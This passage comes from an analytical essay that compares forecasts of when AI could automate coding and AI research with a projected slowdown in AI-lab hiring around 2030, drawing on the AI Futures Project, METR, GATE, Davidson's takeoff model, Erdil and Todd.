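| 2x | Late 2027 | Spring 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 4x | Spring 2027 | Autumn 2027 | Late 2028 |

The Automated Coder arrives well after 2030 only if today's uplift is very low and growth is slow. These dates assume that effective compute keeps growing at its current pace, but a workforce freeze would barely change them. If a hiring freeze in August 2026 had immediately cut the growth of effective compute by 11%, the estimate for a labor share of one third, Kokotajlo's date would slip by less than three months. A 25% cut, the estimate for the higher labor share, would delay it by seven months.

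The revision also extrapolates time horizons and revenue. Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he guessed the parameters for all three methods, which also share projections of compute and labor. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen estimates that confirmed their existing views.

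Another check compares real events with *AI 2027*. By the group's measures, progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so they exclude delays from regulation or deliberate pauses. The group had not updated its projections of compute and labor since December. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August, thought the model was overconfident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. His forecast leaves a 40% chance that AI still cannot replace coders in January 2030, a year after hiring slows in METR's model.

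### Why automated coding may not be enough

An Automated Coder would not necessarily make up for the missing researchers. If coding takes half of researchers' time, making it 20 times as fast raises their overall productivity only 1.9-fold, slightly less than the gain from one more year in which the workforce doubles. To make up for more than a year of missed hiring, AI would also have to do much of the choosing and interpreting of experiments.

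The AI Futures Project expects this to follow fairly quickly. In December, Lifland gave a 60% chance that AI would go from automating coding to far surpassing the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks within three years. Kokotajlo guesses that by the time AI makes coding 10 or 100 times as fast, its research taste will also be improving significantly. The evidence for this is thin. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary, unpublished results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 showed about as much research taste as human experts, but the tasks had checkable answers.

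Benjamin Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, sets out the case that people will remain the bottleneck in AI research. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check an answer, such as a mathematical proof or a program that must pass tests. Nobody can check that quickly whether a research direction deserves a year of work. AI might therefore become superhuman at building experiments while people still decide which ones to run. If the number of researchers stopped growing around 2030, progress would then suffer, because a fixed number of people would have to direct a growing number of experiments.

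Todd replies that AI is improving at this kind of work too. METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection. Skills learned on checkable problems also carry over to other problems, as when OpenAI's o1 improved at legal reasoning, apparently without being trained for it. Judging a strategy is also easier than devising one, so AI systems can grade attempts that no simple program could check. These are good reasons to expect continued improvement, but AI starts from a lower level at this work, so at a similar rate of progress it would still master it later than checkable work. Todd thinks the remaining bottlenecks could delay AGI until the late 2030s.

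### Models that start from the human brain

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE estimate how much compute AGI would need by comparing AI with the human brain. They don't depend on the time-horizon trend, so they are a useful check on the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

Davidson's model divides hardware and software research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists labor, capital and effective compute as separate inputs to research, so a shortage of people can slow progress until AI takes over their tasks. With Davidson's original parameters, the model has AGI arriving in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and that updating the model for this moves the median arrival date to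 the late 2020s or early 2030s.

*GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. In each period, a central planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software. Research has diminishing returns, and AI's contribution to output pays for more research. Expanding computing capacity quickly is costly in the model, which limits how fast investment can grow.

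GATE tracks spending on research rather than the number of researchers, so it has no separate limit on talent. In reality, if AI companies ran out of people to hire, extra spending would mostly raise salaries. With median parameters, GATE forecasts AGI in 2034, after the expected hiring slowdown, but the model does not include the slowdown's effect on research.

GATE's assumption about what AI can replace is also optimistic. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Announcing GATE* that the model assumes software without a body can perfectly substitute for people on every task, which rules out the permanent human bottleneck in Todd's opposing case.

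The main model by Whitfill and colleagues projects time horizons from compute alone, so it cannot show whether AI could replace researchers before hiring slows.

### When AI labor grows faster than human labor

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that research effort by AI will outgrow human research effort even if AI progress slows greatly. They estimate that the compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the compute available to run models grows 2.5x. Companies could therefore run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. Human research effort grows at most 4% a year.

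They also consider a scenario in which AI development runs into physical limits. In that scenario, training compute and the compute for running models each grow about 10,000-fold over a decade, and algorithms improve about 1,000-fold. Together, these raise AI research effort by a factor of 100 billion, or a little over 10x a year. This is much slower than the current trend but still far faster than any growth in the human workforce.

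How long AI would take to catch up after a freeze depends on this growth rate. Suppose the number of human researchers stops growing when AI does 1% as much research labor as people do. If AI labor grows 25x a year, it matches human labor 17 months later. At 10x a year it takes two years, and at 2x a year, nearly seven. So AI labor could still overtake human labor if AI progress slowed, but it could take much longer.

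This calculation assumes that AI systems can do a researcher's whole job. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution. If AI cannot choose good research directions, running 25 times as many copies does not provide 25 times as much research effort, because the copies are idle or less useful while they wait for human direction. The argument is strong once AI is roughly as capable as a human researcher, but it does not establish when that will happen.

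### The case for several more decades

80,000 Hours calls Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Epoch AI, 2025) probably the most influential argument against near-term AGI. Erdil's median estimate was that all remote work would be automated by the mid-2040s, though he gave a 30% chance that it would happen within ten years.

He estimated that if Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, kept growing as it had been, its revenue would roughly match the wages of remote workers in seven or eight years. But he expected its growth to slow well before then, as the revenue growth of internet companies did after 2000.

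Erdil also doubts that AI could automate its own research long before other remote work. Research involves messy details that coding tests leave out, and it needs compute and real-world data as well as labor. Many algorithmic improvements work only at large scale, so he thinks more AI researchers could not sustain progress without more chips. He gave only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would, within a decade, become ten times as fast for at least a few months without much growth in compute.

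On Erdil's timeline, hiring has to slow before AI automates research. Even a company with 3,000 employees in 2030 would need nearly 100 million by 2045 if its workforce kept doubling every year. If the workforce stopped growing around 2030, people would still do much of the research for about 15 years. But if compute and data are the main bottlenecks, as Erdil believes, each year without more researchers would slow progress relatively little.

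Revenue from frontier AI has not followed the path Erdil expected. Todd's figures show it growing faster in 2025 than in 2024, and faster again in the first nine months of 2026. This is evidence against Erdil's dates but not against his view of what limits research, because companies could earn a great deal from AI that writes code and still need people to direct their research.

Surveys also give late dates, but for much harder milestones. In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, AI researchers' median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. AI research is only one occupation, so AI could replace researchers long before reaching either milestone.

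The gap of nearly 70 years between such similar milestones suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording. The group also doubts that most experts have thought deeply about when AGI will arrive. The survey is a reason to be cautious about short timelines, but it gives little direct evidence about a freeze around 2030.

### The forecasts compared

The table compares each automation date with the hiring slowdown that forecasters expect between 2029 and the early 2030s. "Not modeled" means the forecast has no separate estimate of the number of researchers.

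| Forecast | Human researchers | Compute | Automation | Compared with the hiring slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Growth slows over time | Growth slows over time | Coding: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Before or about the same time |
| METR (Kwa) | Double yearly until 2029, then grow 10% | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slower | 99% of AI research: 2032 | After, though AI could replace the lost growth from 2027 with middle values |
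| 80,000 Hours (Todd) | Growth slows in the early 2030s | Growth slows after 2028 | Three scenarios | Depends on the scenario |
| Full Takeoff Model, updated | Separate input to research | Separate input to research | AGI: late 2020s or early 2030s | Before or about the same time |
| *GATE* | Not modeled | Depends on investment | AGI: 2034 | After |
| Whitfill and colleagues, main model | Not modeled | Growth slows after about 2028 | No date for research automation | Cannot be compared |
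| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | All human research grows at most 4% a year | Growth continues, possibly more slowly | No fixed date | Cannot be compared |
| Erdil | Not modeled | Spending growth slows | All remote work: mid-2040s | After |
| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Not modeled | Not modeled | Every task: 2047; every occupation: 2116 | After, but for broader milestones |

Todd's three scenarios allow for each of these outcomes. He gives about a 40% chance to a *fast* scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years. Research automation would then probably arrive before any shortage of researchers slowed progress. He gives about a 30% chance to a *medium* scenario, in which AI has not had such effects by 2029 and progress starts to slow. If AI is close by then, it probably still automates coding in the early 2030s, so the slowdown might last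 only a few years.

The remaining 30% covers other outcomes, including a *long* scenario in which AI handles clearly defined tasks well but cannot do open-ended work. If the economy could not supply enough compute to overcome this, people would remain essential for decades. Todd assumes no major pause in AI development and says each probability could easily change by 25 percentage points from day to day.

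### What decides which comes first

Kokotajlo and Lifland mainly disagree about dates. They use the same model, in which AI first automates coding and then improves at research taste, but their April median dates for automated coding were two years apart. New measurements of how much AI speeds up coding could narrow this gap. If the number of human researchers stopped growing in 2029, that would be about a year before AI could replace coders on Lifland's forecast, but after it could on Kokotajlo's.

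MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a rapidly growing population of AI researchers to speed up technology, but Erdil thinks limited compute and data would hold those researchers back. Todd's opposing case adds that people could remain necessary for work that is hard to check. Faster progress on coding benchmarks would do little to settle either dispute, because AI could automate all coding and still face these limits.

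Research uplift would be more informative than coding uplift. If coding uplift reached 20x while research as a whole stayed near 2x, people would still be the bottleneck, and slower hiring would still slow progress. If research uplift kept rising along with coding uplift, AI would be taking over the rest of the work, and a hiring freeze would matter less each year. Kokotajlo would like a high-quality study of coding uplift every six months. Studies of whole research projects would help more with this question, though they would take longer and cost more.

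When hiring slows also depends on how well automation goes. If AI becomes useful for more kinds of work, revenue can pay for more chips and researchers, which postpones a slowdown caused by lack of money. If AI gets stuck on work that is hard to check, Todd expects companies eventually to run out of new tasks to automate. Their revenue would then stop growing, cheaper open models would catch up, and investment in both compute and research would slow. The workforce is therefore most likely to stop growing before AI can automate research in cases where compute growth also slows, which are the cases where losing the growth in researchers would delay progress most.
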